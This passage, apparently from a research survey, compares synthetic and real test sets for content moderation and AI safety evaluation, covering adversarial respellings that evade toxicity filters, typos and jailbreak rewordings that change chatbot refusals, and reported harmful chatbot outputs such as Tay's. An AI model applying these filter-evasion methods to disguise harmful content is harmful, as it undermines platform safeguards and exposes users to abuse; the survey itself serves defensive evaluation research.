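The four systems rank in the same order on the stress test as on the Reddit posts, so the stress test is useful for choosing between them. But the gap between the best and worst systems is about 67 points on the stress test and 4 on Reddit. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in the Reddit set are misspelled. At that rate, their fitted lines predict a loss of 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. This difference would explain less than half of the Reddit gap, even if real misspellings did as much harm as swapped letters. About another point of the gap was already present on clean text, and the rest presumably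 comes from vocabulary and style.

The difference in scale also means that a developer who relied on the stress test would add a spelling corrector that makes translations of real posts worse. When at least half of the words contained errors, correcting the text with a spelling model before OPUS translated it raised the score by more than 40 points. On the Reddit posts, the same correction lowered every system's score by at least a point, because there were few errors to fix and the corrector also changed words that were fine.

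Peters and Martins also used a set of tweets that people had rewritten in standard spelling. Researchers usually start with clean text and alter it, but here the unusual spelling was the original and the clean version was made for research. About 7% of the English words differed between the two versions. For English to German, the unusual spelling lowered an automatic estimate of translation quality by 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 points for GPT-3.5. Moderation researchers could do the same with real harmful posts, correcting only the spelling and checking whether a model's verdict changes.

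Researchers who add artificial errors can report how severe they are. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) adds typing errors to test questions at three levels of severity. It describes the most severe level as a stress test rather than typical everyday error, and notes that the changes at the higher levels may remove information needed for the answer.

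### Respellings collected from social media

The errors in these translation studies were mostly accidental, but people also misspell words on purpose, as in "st*pid". Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 variant spellings from 18 million sentences in nine data sets, most of which contain insults, hate speech or rumours. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code for its sound and treats lookalike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same. It then groups words with the same code and nearly the same spelling, so a search for "democrats" also finds "demokRATs".

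This method makes some mistakes, such as counting "maim" and "mam" as versions of one word, as Ye and colleagues point out. Respellings from one place may also be rare in another. Only 55.7% of ANTHRO's variants of offensive words appeared in the news comments that Le and colleagues checked, though this was more than TextBugger's 7.1%.

Le and colleagues then tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. When they replaced words at random with human respellings, the share that Perspective caught fell from 95% to 90% with a quarter of each comment altered, and to 82% with half altered. (The paper calls this share "precision", but the set contained only toxic comments, so it must be the share caught.) When a program instead searched for the changes that would hurt detection most, Perspective caught 12%. The program could also use TextBugger's artificial variants, so the two results aren't perfectly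 comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from the search. A test made up largely of spellings that people really use can therefore still be far harder than what they normally post.

Some artificial attacks look powerful only because the model under test lacks a basic defence. VIPER, an attack that adds accents to letters, got nearly every toxic text past a RoBERTa classifier, but it succeeded only 5% to 17% of the time after a simple program removed the accents. Human respellings were much harder to clean up. Le and colleagues removed accents, converted lookalike characters and ran a spelling corrector, but an attack using ANTHRO's human-written variants still succeeded on 80% to 91% of the texts. The spelling corrector had learned from common errors and rule-based ones, while people repeat letters, add hyphens and hide one word inside another.

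Training on human respellings helped mainly against human respellings. Training a BERT classifier on variants from the news comments reduced the share of attacked toxic comments it let through from 72% to 41%. When the attack could also use artificial variants, the share rose back to 72%. Belinkov and Bisk had found a similar limit when training on artificial errors, as their system did well only on the kinds of error it had seen in training.

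### How NoisyHate was made

Ye and colleagues used ANTHRO's respellings to build NoisyHate, the test on which Perspective's detection rate fell from 81.4% to 67.2%. They built it in four steps:

1. They started with about 2 million public comments that already had toxicity labels. They removed special characters, emojis, links and numbers, and dropped comments containing non-standard English words. This left about 132,000.
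2. They trained a BERT classifier on the comments and deleted one word at a time from each sentence to see how much the toxicity score changed. The word with the largest effect was the one to alter.
3. They looked up respellings of that word in ANTHRO and chose among them in a way that favoured rarer types. This produced 2,120 sentences.
4. They showed each pair of original and altered sentences to five crowd workers. The workers had to click on the altered word and then rate how well the respelling could stand in for the original. Removing failed attention checks left 1,707 sentences, of which the workers' ratings kept 1,339.

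NoisyHate is only partly natural. The first step removed comments that already had odd spellings, and the third step put other people's respellings into the comments that remained. Someone who disguises an insult may also write the rest of the sentence differently, for instance by leaving the target unnamed, and NoisyHate contains none of these differences.

The last step also changed the mix of respellings. Workers kept 88.8% of the sentences in which capital letters formed a second word, as in "repubLIEcans", but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters. Removing unreadable sentences makes sense, but the final proportions reflect what the workers found convincing, and nobody has compared them with those on a real platform. The set also contains only toxic comments, so it cannot show how often a model flags harmless ones with odd spellings, such as "our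 countrrry is beautiful".

BERT caught 55.7% of the respelled comments, second only to Perspective. It may have been at a disadvantage because a BERT classifier had chosen which words to alter. Spelling correction would have helped, but not enough, as Google's search suggestions restored 75.5% of the altered words and a research tool called NeuSpell restored 58.3%. Of the words with special characters, Google restored only 32%, while a simple dictionary-based program restored 81%.

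The retest of old attacks on Perspective covered only four sentences. Besides "bullshkt" and "idiiot", these included "mo.ron", whose score rose from 0.13 to 0.86, and a comment with a politician's name disguised, which rose from 0.27 to 0.74. By 2022 all four scored above 0.5. Four examples are too few for a failure rate, and they were presumably among the most striking found. But the same version of Perspective still missed a third of the comments in NoisyHate, so correcting the published examples had not solved the problem of respellings in general. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed tests can also understate how well persistent users evade moderation.

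### Test rules based on real messages

Researchers can also study how people disguise messages and then write rules that imitate them. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 English and Chinese messages from collections of hateful tweets, text-message spam, shopping comments and abusive posts. Three annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and decided that the writers of 121 had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter. The researchers derived eleven kinds of change from these examples, affecting characters, words or whole sentences. A program then applied these changes to other toxic texts.

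Across several tests of each product, the altered texts got past Google's moderation software up to 83.9% of the time, Huawei's up to 82.5% and Baidu's up to 51%. Retraining a model on the altered texts reduced its error rate to between 0% and 5.9%, but the test cases came from the same program. The translation experiments showed that a model can become very good at handling one program's changes without improving much on real ones.

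Deliberate alteration occurred in 8.2% of the toxic messages, so about nine in ten were in plain language. The share on a platform could be quite different, because the messages came from collections made for research on spam and abuse. Even so, the count of 121 may be the most useful number in the study, because it gives testers a rough starting point for the weighted average that a comparison with real traffic requires. Testers who apply each of the eleven kinds of change equally often are assuming that all of them are equally common.

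### Real edits to whole passages

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested models on human-written Wikipedia paragraphs before and after people had edited them for reasons unrelated to testing language models. Many reading tests consist of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, so the researchers searched each article's edit history for an older version of a paragraph and the version that replaced it. They asked models the same questions about both, keeping only questions whose accepted answers still appeared in the new version.

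The edits only slightly lowered the scores of older encoder models such as BERT, which select an answer from the passage rather than writing one. On two standard SQuAD data sets, no encoder model lost more than 1.6% of its original score overall. The largest loss in any category was 3.06%, on questions that the passage could answer.

The researchers then searched for edits that had caused encoder models to fail and tested larger models on those passages. GPT-4o lost 7.8% of its original score on one of the resulting sets and 6.2% on the other. Falcon-7B had the largest loss, at 28.3%. Nothing in these sets is artificial, but they are still stress tests because the researchers chose the passages for the failures they caused. The results show that different kinds of models share some weaknesses, but they don't measure how much an ordinary edit affects GPT-4o.

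On seven other data sets, where Wu and colleagues did not select for failures, the scores of thirteen language models fell by an average of 3.9% to 22.2%, depending on the data set. The largest loss was on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. Some of that loss may not reflect model errors, because an edit can change a figure that the question depends on, and a model that reads the new passage correctly can then be marked wrong for not giving the old answer. Human checkers reviewed 210 of the SQuAD failures and found that 86% still had a valid answer, so even on these simpler questions about one failure in seven was unfairly counted against the model.

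The type of edit hardly predicted whether a model would fail. Ordinary copy-editing contributed to more than 40% of the failures, and vandalism sometimes helped a model get the right answer. The edit's position mattered more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where the models still succeeded, but in only 34.5% of those where at least one failed. This suggests that researchers should record both the type of edit and whether it affects the words that determine the label.

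Wu and colleagues also retrained encoder models on real edits and on thirteen kinds of artificial change. Both generally made the models more resistant to real edits, and in some cases the artificial changes helped more. This contradicts Belinkov and Bisk's result, although the tasks, models and changes were different. The artificial changes may have helped more in those cases because a program can produce as many variations as needed, while an edit history contains only the edits people made. Examples that are too unrealistic to measure failure well can still be useful for training.

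The study tests reading comprehension, not safety. Wikipedia editors usually want to make a text clearer, while someone disguising a threat wants to confuse a filter without confusing people. The small losses among encoder models are therefore no reason to expect moderation models to handle disguised threats well.

### Typing errors in harmful requests

Typing errors can also affect whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open-source models on harmful requests with small changes, including typos and paraphrases. Some changes led a model that had responded safely to give an unsafe answer, while others led a model that had answered unsafely to refuse.

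An overall failure rate can hide the effects of text changes. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 harmful requests, and adding typos makes it answer five that it had refused and refuse five that it had answered. The failure rate is still 20%, but the model's behaviour has changed on ten requests. Researchers should therefore report changes in each direction separately. They should also repeat the unaltered requests, because many models give different answers to the same text, and some of the changes may have nothing to do with the typos.

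Zinjad and colleagues made their changes to harmful requests, so their results don't show whether typos also lead a model to refuse harmless ones.

### Invented slang in real tweets

New slang is difficult to test because a word that is new today may be in the next model's training data. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, imitated new slang by replacing ambiguous words in real tweets with the names of Pokémon. They used 80 tweets about opioids that contained words such as "smack" or "blues", and 80 that used the same words in other senses. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 which tweets were about opioids.

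On the original posts, each model was right at least 90% of the time. With the invented slang, the models' average recall was 58.7%, so they missed about 33 of the 80 opioid posts. Precision stayed above 92% for every model, so they rarely flagged other posts by mistake. This test put artificial slang into real sentences, whereas NoisyHate artificially combined real respellings with sentences. Pokémon names may be harder than real slang, because the models have already learned another meaning for them, and because real slang often appears alongside other drug terms that reveal its meaning. A better test would use slang that appeared after a model's training ended, in the posts where people first used it.

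The same study measured how common opioid meanings are in a random 1% sample of Twitter from September 2022. Of about 100 million tweets, 5,895 contained "smack", and Carpenter and colleagues found that 28 of those were about opioids. Gemini found 27 of the 28 but also flagged 45 others, for a precision of 37.5%. The human annotator had marked 25 of those 45 as "unsure", so some of these flags may have been correct. The slang test had equal numbers of opioid and other posts, which made high precision much easier.

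Real posts also revealed errors in the human labels. All four models flagged one tweet that mentioned "actavis", but the annotator had marked it as unrelated to opioids. The researchers found that Actavis was a company that had made a codeine cough syrup, and concluded that the models were probably right. If they had counted every disagreement with the annotator as a model error, they would have recorded four failures for this tweet.

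## The same failure tested on generated and real examples

Researchers can easily insert a respelled word into a real post, but when a failure depends on a whole video or conversation, they often generate the test material from scratch. To find out whether the failure also occurs in real material, they can assemble a *matched real set*, a set of real examples picked to show the same failure as a synthetic test set. They then run the same models on both sets and compare the results.

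The comparison is most informative when the generated and real examples differ only in their source. Both sets should cover the same topics in the same proportions, use the same definition of harm, and be about equally hard for people to judge.

### Videos whose parts are harmless

A video can be harmful even if none of its parts is. For example, it might show people of one ethnic group eating dinner and then cut to pigs at a trough. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study visual cases like this, where the harm comes from the sequence of scenes, and audio-visual cases, where it comes from combining sound and picture. They had noticed such videos on social media, and both TikTok examples they publish convey a racist message. Existing safety datasets contained almost no videos of this kind, partly because searches for keywords or suspicious images don't find them.

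They therefore built a system of language models to produce the videos. One model planned a video for a given type of harm. Other models checked that each planned part was harmless by itself and that the parts together conveyed the intended harm, and sent back plans that failed. Another model turned each approved plan into instructions for a video generator, and another wrote an explanation of how the harm arose. The system also made harmless videos on the same themes. Human reviewers checked every video and explanation and rejected 4.75% of them, which left 9,725 videos, 6,742 visual and 2,983 audio-visual.

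The matched real set came from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. It contains 128 visual and 50 audio-visual cases that people verified against the same definition, plus 122 harmless videos on related topics.

Wang and colleagues also asked 20 people about 144 videos drawn from both sources. One group watched whole videos, and another saw only the separate parts in shuffled order. The first group called the real harmful videos harmful 93.75% of the time, compared with 96.25% for generated visual cases and 98.13% for generated audio-visual ones. The second group rarely saw harm in the parts of either real or generated videos. So the real and generated sets follow one definition and are about equally clear to people. It is less certain that they contain the same mix of topics.

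The researchers then asked models to judge the videos, first with a general instruction and then with a list of eight types of harm and their definitions. A detection counted only if both the verdict and the explanation were right, in the judgment of another model, Gemini 3 Flash. These are the results for visual cases:

| Model and instructions | Generated cases detected | Real cases detected | 95% interval for real cases |
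|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no guidance | 17.9% | 42 of 128 (32.8%) | 25% to 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, list of harms | 44.3% | 45 of 128 (35.2%) | 27% to 44% |
| GPT-5.4, no guidance | 11.2% | 16 of 128 (12.5%) | 8% to 19% |
| GPT-5.4, list of harms | 14.5% | 24 of 128 (18.8%) | 13% to 26% |

Without guidance, Gemini did almost twice as well on real videos as on generated ones. With the list, it did 9 points worse on the real ones. The generated test therefore exaggerates Gemini's weakness under one prompt and understates it under the other. The first gap is too large to put down to chance in the real set, while the second is only just outside the interval. For GPT-5.4, both generated rates fall inside the intervals, so there is no clear difference in either direction. (The intervals cover chance error only. They treat the 128 videos as a random draw from all videos of this kind, which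 they are not.)

A different mix of topics could explain the first gap. Without guidance, Gemini detected 48.8% of the generated videos about risky activities but only 9.5% of those about discrimination and 3.9% of the political ones. A set of real videos that included many risky activities could produce a detection rate of 32.8% even if real and generated videos on each topic were equally hard to detect.

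Differences in topic don't so easily explain why the list helped so little on real videos. It raised Gemini's detection by 26.4 points on the generated set but by only 2.3 points, or three videos, on the real one. Among the generated videos, the gain was at least 11 points for each of the eight types of harm, so no mix of them would give an expected gain as small as 2.3. The list may have helped more on generated videos because the generating system started from the same eight types, so the list described what those videos were designed to contain. But the audio-visual results don't fit this explanation, because there the list had a similar effect on both sets, raising Gemini's detections from 9 to 18 of 50 real videos and from 15.9% to 36.4% of generated ones.

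The cause is unclear, but the practical risk is that a developer who tested Gemini only on the generated visual cases would conclude that adding the policy to the prompt solves a good part of the problem.

### Whether generation caused the failure

Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure is not an artefact of synthetic data, and their evidence supports this. If odd footage or contrived plots had caused it, the models should have detected most of the real videos, which people found easy to judge. But the best result on visual cases missed 83 of 128, and even at the upper end of its interval, more than half would go undetected.

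After the researchers trained several sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on generated videos, the models became much better at detecting harmful real ones and remained about as accurate on harmless videos. This further suggests that generated and real videos have a good deal in common. To check whether models were missing some of the scenes, the researchers also gave three models 64 frames of each generated video instead of 8, which changed their results by at most 1.7 points.

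The real set contains no videos with overt harm, so the results don't show whether the models would have caught those. This makes it harder to tell how much of the failure comes from spreading the harm across several parts. GPT-5.4 without guidance passed all 122 harmless videos and detected only 16 of the 128 visual cases. A model that rarely flags anything would also produce this pattern. The scoring counts a video flagged for the wrong reason as a miss, although on a platform that flag might still send the video to a human reviewer.

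Wang and colleagues also call the failure "widespread". It is widespread among models, since all 38 that they tested detected fewer than 45% of the generated cases. But people chose the 178 harmful videos because they fitted a definition, so that number can't be used to estimate how many others exist or how common the failure is on platforms.

The selection could also have affected the detection rates. Searchers can include only harm they recognise, so they may have missed videos that rely on references familiar to a small community. The platforms may also have already removed the most obvious cases (survivorship bias). Both problems call for a random sample, but collecting one here would take an unusually large amount of work, because people would have to watch many ordinary videos in full, with the sound on. Sampling suspicious posts more heavily would save little of that work, since a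 simple classifier that looks at single frames or keywords would give these videos a low score.

### Matching examples one by one

A stronger design would match individual examples as well as whole sets. For each real video, researchers could generate one with the same topic, message and structure, then run the model on both.

Suppose they did this for 128 real videos (the numbers are invented). The model detects both members of 32 pairs, only the generated video in 25 pairs, only the real one in 10, and neither in 61. It has then detected 57 generated videos (44.5%) and 42 real ones (32.8%), a difference of 11.7 points. If b and c are the numbers of pairs in which it detected only one video, and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the difference is

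**√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n**

The standard error here is 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 21 points. Treating the same results as two unrelated sets of 128 videos would have widened the interval to between just below zero and 24, which would not have ruled out there being no difference. Pairing helps because a hard topic is usually hard in both versions, so it affects both rates alike.

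Kim, An and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *KSAFE-MM*. They tested 12 models that answer questions about images, so a failure is a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. They gathered 533 sensitive topics in Korean society, found images for them through Google Search, and had a language model write questions about the images. An image generator then made pictures from those questions. Another model reworded the questions using ten known techniques for getting past safety training.

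For 10 of the 12 models, the real images led to harmful answers slightly more often than the synthetic ones. The average difference was only 0.6 points. The largest differences were 5.6 points for one version of Qwen3-VL, which did worse with real images, and 6.0 points for Phi-4, which did better with them. The three most vulnerable models and the three least vulnerable were the same in both tests. Kim and colleagues conclude that synthetic images reveal risks similar to those of real ones.

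This comparison controls well for topic and label, because the synthetic images came from questions written for the real ones. Difficulty also seems similar, at least by an automatic measure of how well each image fits its question. But the gap between real and synthetic images could be small because the images have little effect on the answers. Gemma 27B gave harmful answers to 13.4% of the plainly worded questions and to 74.2% of those reworded with the most effective technique. If wording has such a large effect, even poor synthetic images might give nearly the same result as real ones. Asking the questions with no image would show how much the images contribute. The choice of image clearly affected Phi-4, which refused 21.1% of requests with synthetic images and 41.1% with real ones.

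The real images came from a web search, and models wrote all the questions. The results therefore suggest that a synthetic picture can replace a real one in this test, but they are not evidence that Korean users post such pictures or ask such questions.

### Generated hate speech and tweets

Other comparisons change much more than whether the examples are generated or real. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation models on several existing datasets. It reports macro F1, which is the average of one score for harmful text and another for harmless text, each combining precision and sensitivity. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing on a balanced set scores about 0.5.

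OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard averaged 0.92 on GPT HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests written by a language model, but scored 0.65 and 0.66 on a set of tweets labelled for hate. Machlovi and colleagues suggest that the models have adapted too closely to the predictable language of generated text. For example, Llama Guard did well on generated hate against immigrants but failed to flag tweets that demanded sending migrants back.

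The generated set, GPT HateCheck, seems easy to learn. The researchers trained their own model, SafePhi, on datasets labelled by people and then on just 10% of GPT HateCheck, which was enough for it to match the leading models on the rest of the set.

But their other results suggest that whether a dataset is generated or real is a poor guide to its difficulty. They also class the OffensiveLang dataset as synthetic, and on it both OpenAI's model and Llama Guard scored only 0.56, lower than on the tweets. Scores on human-written data varied just as widely. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, averaged 0.98 on Reddit comments labelled for emotion, while some scores on subtler material were as low as 0.45.

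The study did not match the generated and real examples on topic, label or difficulty. The datasets have different authors, subjects and definitions of hate, and some of the human labels are doubtful. One dataset labels the tweet "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" as offensive. Neither Llama Guard nor OpenAI's model flagged it, and the study counts this as an error for each. A fairer test would take the topics and targets from the tweets, generate new text about them, and have the same people label both the tweets and the generated text without knowing which was which.

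### Generated and human-written requests about self-harm

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four unnamed chatbots on requests about self-harm and found that generated requests can give higher or lower results than human-written ones. The human-written requests came from an earlier study of suicidal thoughts in social media forums. The researchers had a language model write one set of generic requests and produced a more elaborate set with their own method, NodeSyn. NodeSyn divides a subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics, searches for published documents about them, notes which groups of people are affected, and writes requests from that information.

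A response counted as unsafe if it encouraged self-harm, gave too much detail, or failed to offer help where it should have. These are the shares of unsafe responses:

| | Human-written requests | Generic generated requests | NodeSyn requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Model B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Model C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| Model D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |
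| Average | 7.9% | 5.1% | 16.5% |

The average failure rate was about a third lower on generic requests than on human-written ones, and twice as high on NodeSyn requests. For medical advice, where a failure meant answering without saying that the chatbot isn't a doctor, the average rates were 23.6% for human-written requests, 6.5% for generic ones and 29.8% for NodeSyn. In that case, the NodeSyn rate was much closer than the generic rate to the human-written one.

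The wording may be part of the reason, since Rashid and colleagues found that the human-written and NodeSyn requests were more indirect than the generic ones. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) similarly found that widely used safety datasets rely too heavily on openly alarming language, which realistic harmful requests rarely contain.

Rashid and colleagues treat a higher failure rate as a sign of a better test. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the requests are realistic, because a realistic set should produce about the same failure rate as real requests. They also describe their data as grounded in documented harms, but a published paper about a problem doesn't show how people with that problem write to a chatbot.

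The sets share a broad subject but not specific topics, and nobody matched their difficulty. The "unsafe" label may also apply unevenly. A large share of Model B's unsafe responses to NodeSyn requests came from questions about injury severity, written from a researcher's viewpoint. A factual answer with no helpline number could count as unsafe under the scoring rules, though a researcher might find it appropriate. Someone describing their own suicidal thoughts in a forum needs a different response. Some of the gap between the two sets may therefore come from differences in who seems to be asking.

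The same uncertainty affects the tests of guard models, which screen requests before a chatbot answers. One guard model classed 56.4% of the NodeSyn self-harm requests as safe, compared with 13.7% of the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness in the model. But some of the requests it classed as safe may really be safe, unless people have confirmed that each one is harmful and not just about self-harm.

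### Health misinformation from models and from Reddit

Before running a safety test, researchers can also check whether generated and real examples are alike. In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) had three language models produce health misinformation and compared it with 791 Reddit posts labelled as misinformation. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart in balanced mixtures, using only the words and short phrases in each text.

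The classifiers distinguished generated misinformation from Reddit misinformation with 99.0% accuracy, but true Reddit posts from false ones with only 86.5% accuracy. The researchers had removed links, special characters and capital letters, so formatting alone doesn't explain the difference. The models wrote structured arguments, while Reddit users relied more on personal stories.

Classifiers separated generated misinformation from true Reddit posts with 99.3% accuracy, but they could have done this by recognising a language model's style, without learning anything about whether a claim is true. To test whether generated examples are useful for building a misinformation detector, one could train a detector on the generated misinformation and measure how much of the Reddit misinformation it catches.

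The generated texts and the Reddit posts only partly matched in topic. All the generated texts concerned three false claims: that vaccines are linked to mpox, that colloidal silver is beneficial, and that the COVID-19 pandemic was a hoax. But 631 of the Reddit posts came from an earlier collection, which the researchers had filtered for general words such as "health" and "medication". A classifier could therefore get many answers right from the topic alone. To separate style from topic, the researchers would need Reddit posts making the same three claims.

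The Reddit labels are also less reliable than those of the generated texts. Gemini had labelled the other 160 posts as misinformation, but Hussain and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 20 were not. Several were jokes, sarcastic remarks or accounts of personal experience with a medicine. Only 18 of the 981 model responses had been wrongly labelled as misinformation. Real posts are harder to label for the same reason they are harder to moderate, so a matched real set needs more human checking than the generated set.

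### Starting from reported failures

Researchers can also start with real failures and create artificial counterparts. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents involving AI systems and found 68 harmful chatbot conversations that were documented well enough to use. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay told a Twitter user that the Holocaust "was made up". In another, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist.

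For each conversation, the researchers made a repaired version in which the user's messages stay the same but the chatbot behaves acceptably. GPT-4o drafted the new replies, and people edited them. This controls topic almost perfectly, since each pair differs only in the replies. The researchers then tested whether existing safeguards would flag the harmful version and pass the repaired one. These are some of the results:

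| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Repaired conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard, a set of open-source filters, caught many failures but also flagged 35 of the 68 repaired conversations, which were acceptable. That is a false positive rate of 51%. The paper reports 40%, which is those 35 mistakes as a share of all 87 conversations LLM Guard flagged.

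The low scores for Perspective and OpenAI Moderation cover many failures that toxicity filters aren't designed to detect, so they don't measure what share of hateful posts these systems miss. More than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved false or invented information, and others involved unauthorised promises to customers or replies that ignored the question. The general-purpose models also had an advantage because they had instructions describing the ten kinds of failure in the collection and could read whole conversations. GPT-4o may have had a further advantage on the repaired versions because it drafted them.

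These failures really happened, but the collection is far from a random sample. Damage to a company's reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of the incidents, as one would expect of cases that became known through news reports and social media. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice might go unreported and never appear in the collection. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and advise against using the 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark.

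## Hate speech detectors on a random sample of tweets

The real posts in the comparisons so far came mostly from searches or news reports, so those comparisons couldn't show how a detector performs on ordinary traffic. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled from an archive of every public tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They dropped retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000. The archive captured tweets about ten minutes after they were posted, so Twitter had little time to delete any first.

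Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Hateful tweets attacked people for belonging to a group, while offensive ones contained insults, threats or swearing but no such attack. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Agreement on the difficult ones must have been lower, because most tweets are harmless and easy to label.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones, by a factor of 2.5 in French and 19 in Portuguese.

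### Three tests of the same detectors

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity, and up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers for each language or country as of August 2024. They also tested two small language models released that year, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They measured *average precision*, which shows how well a detector ranks hateful posts above others. It is calculated by sorting the posts from highest score to lowest, finding the share of posts that are hateful from the top of the list down to each hateful post, and averaging these shares. If the only hateful posts in a list of ten are first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75%.

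The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck (a set of cases written for testing), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The 9.4% average includes some weak models, but even the best detector for each language or country averaged only about 20% on the tweets.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues built *HateCheck* (2020) to find out which kinds of sentence hate speech detectors get wrong. They wrote tests for 18 kinds of hateful sentence and 11 kinds of harmless one, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They made most of the 3,728 cases by inserting the names of groups into templates, and designed the harmless cases to resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" to match "I hate immigrants". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, and the comparison with random tweets uses HateCheck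 cases in six languages.

HateCheck is good at finding specific weaknesses. Perspective caught 98.6% of the sentences that openly expressed hatred of a group, but also flagged 84.4% of those that quoted hate to condemn it. The overall score is harder to interpret, partly because 68.8% of the cases are hateful.

### How rarity lowers precision

As the RedNote comments showed, precision falls when harmful posts are rare, even if a detector recognises them equally well. The general formula is:

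**precision = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))**

Take a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and run it on two sets of 10,000 posts:

| | 70% hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 7,000 | 70 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 5,600 | 56 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 150 | about 497 |
| Precision | 97% | 10% |

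Average precision is an average of precisions, so it falls for the same reason. A detector that ranked posts at random would score about 69% on HateCheck and about 0.7% on the random tweets. The detectors scored 87.2% on HateCheck, only about a quarter higher than chance, and 9.4% on the random tweets, about 13 times chance.

A rough calculation shows that the rarity of hateful tweets could explain nearly all of the fall in Perspective's average precision, from 95.1% on the English HateCheck cases to 10.1% on English tweets (95% interval 6.6% to 13.6%). Suppose that the detector's scores for hateful and acceptable posts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, set far enough apart to give the HateCheck result. If the same curves applied to the English tweets, of which 0.4% were hateful, average precision would be about 12%.

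So the rarity of hateful tweets could account for nearly all of Perspective's fall in English. Perspective may still make different errors on the two sets, because HateCheck's harmless cases are harder than ordinary harmless tweets and its hateful cases are more explicit than much real hate. The effects of these two differences may roughly cancel out. In German, where 1.0% of tweets were hateful, the same calculation predicts about 26%, assuming a similar share of hateful test cases. The measured figure was 18.8%, with an upper limit of 23.2%, so rarity probably explains only part of the fall in German.

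### What rarity does not explain

These are Perspective's results by language:

| Language | Average precision on HateCheck | Average precision on random tweets | 95% interval for random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% | 32% to 44% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% | 28% to 40% |
| German | 96.0% | 18.8% | 14% to 23% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% | 8% to 21% |
| Indonesian | not tested | 11.1% | 5% to 17% |
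| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% | 5% to 16% |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% | 7% to 14% |
| Turkish | not tested | 6.5% | 3% to 10% |

HateCheck scores for the six languages are within about seven points of each other and don't reflect the large differences on real tweets. On real tweets, the best detector for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across the other three. But English did no better than Arabic, even though researchers have produced far more data and models for English.

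Differences in prevalence don't account for these gaps. A follow-up study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), examined 30,000 random tweets per language from the same day, labelled under Twitter's own rules. Hateful tweets made up 0.6% of the French sample and 0.5% of the Turkish one, yet the best detector's average precision was 31% in French and 2% in Turkish. The best detector in Turkish was Perspective, which doesn't officially support the language. In Portuguese, only 0.1% of tweets were hateful, and the best detector's average precision was 21%.

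The rarity of hate speech also doesn't easily explain why some detectors changed rank. An open-source Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on academic datasets and 3.5% on random tweets, while Perspective scored 65.5% and 11.1%. A Spanish classifier fell from 72.6% to 8.2%, and Perspective only from 50.9% to 34.1%. Rarity lowers every detector's score, but it wouldn't usually reverse the order of two detectors by this much. The open-source classifiers had probably learned features specific to the academic datasets, and may even have trained on some of the same posts. Anyone who chose a detector from these academic results would have picked the worse one, whereas the stress tests of translation models ranked the systems correctly.

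The two language models usually did worse than the classifiers, though the scoring put them at a disadvantage. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model about a tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. With only four possible scores, many tweets must have tied, so the models could not rank the worst tweets above doubtful ones.

### Which tweets the detectors got wrong

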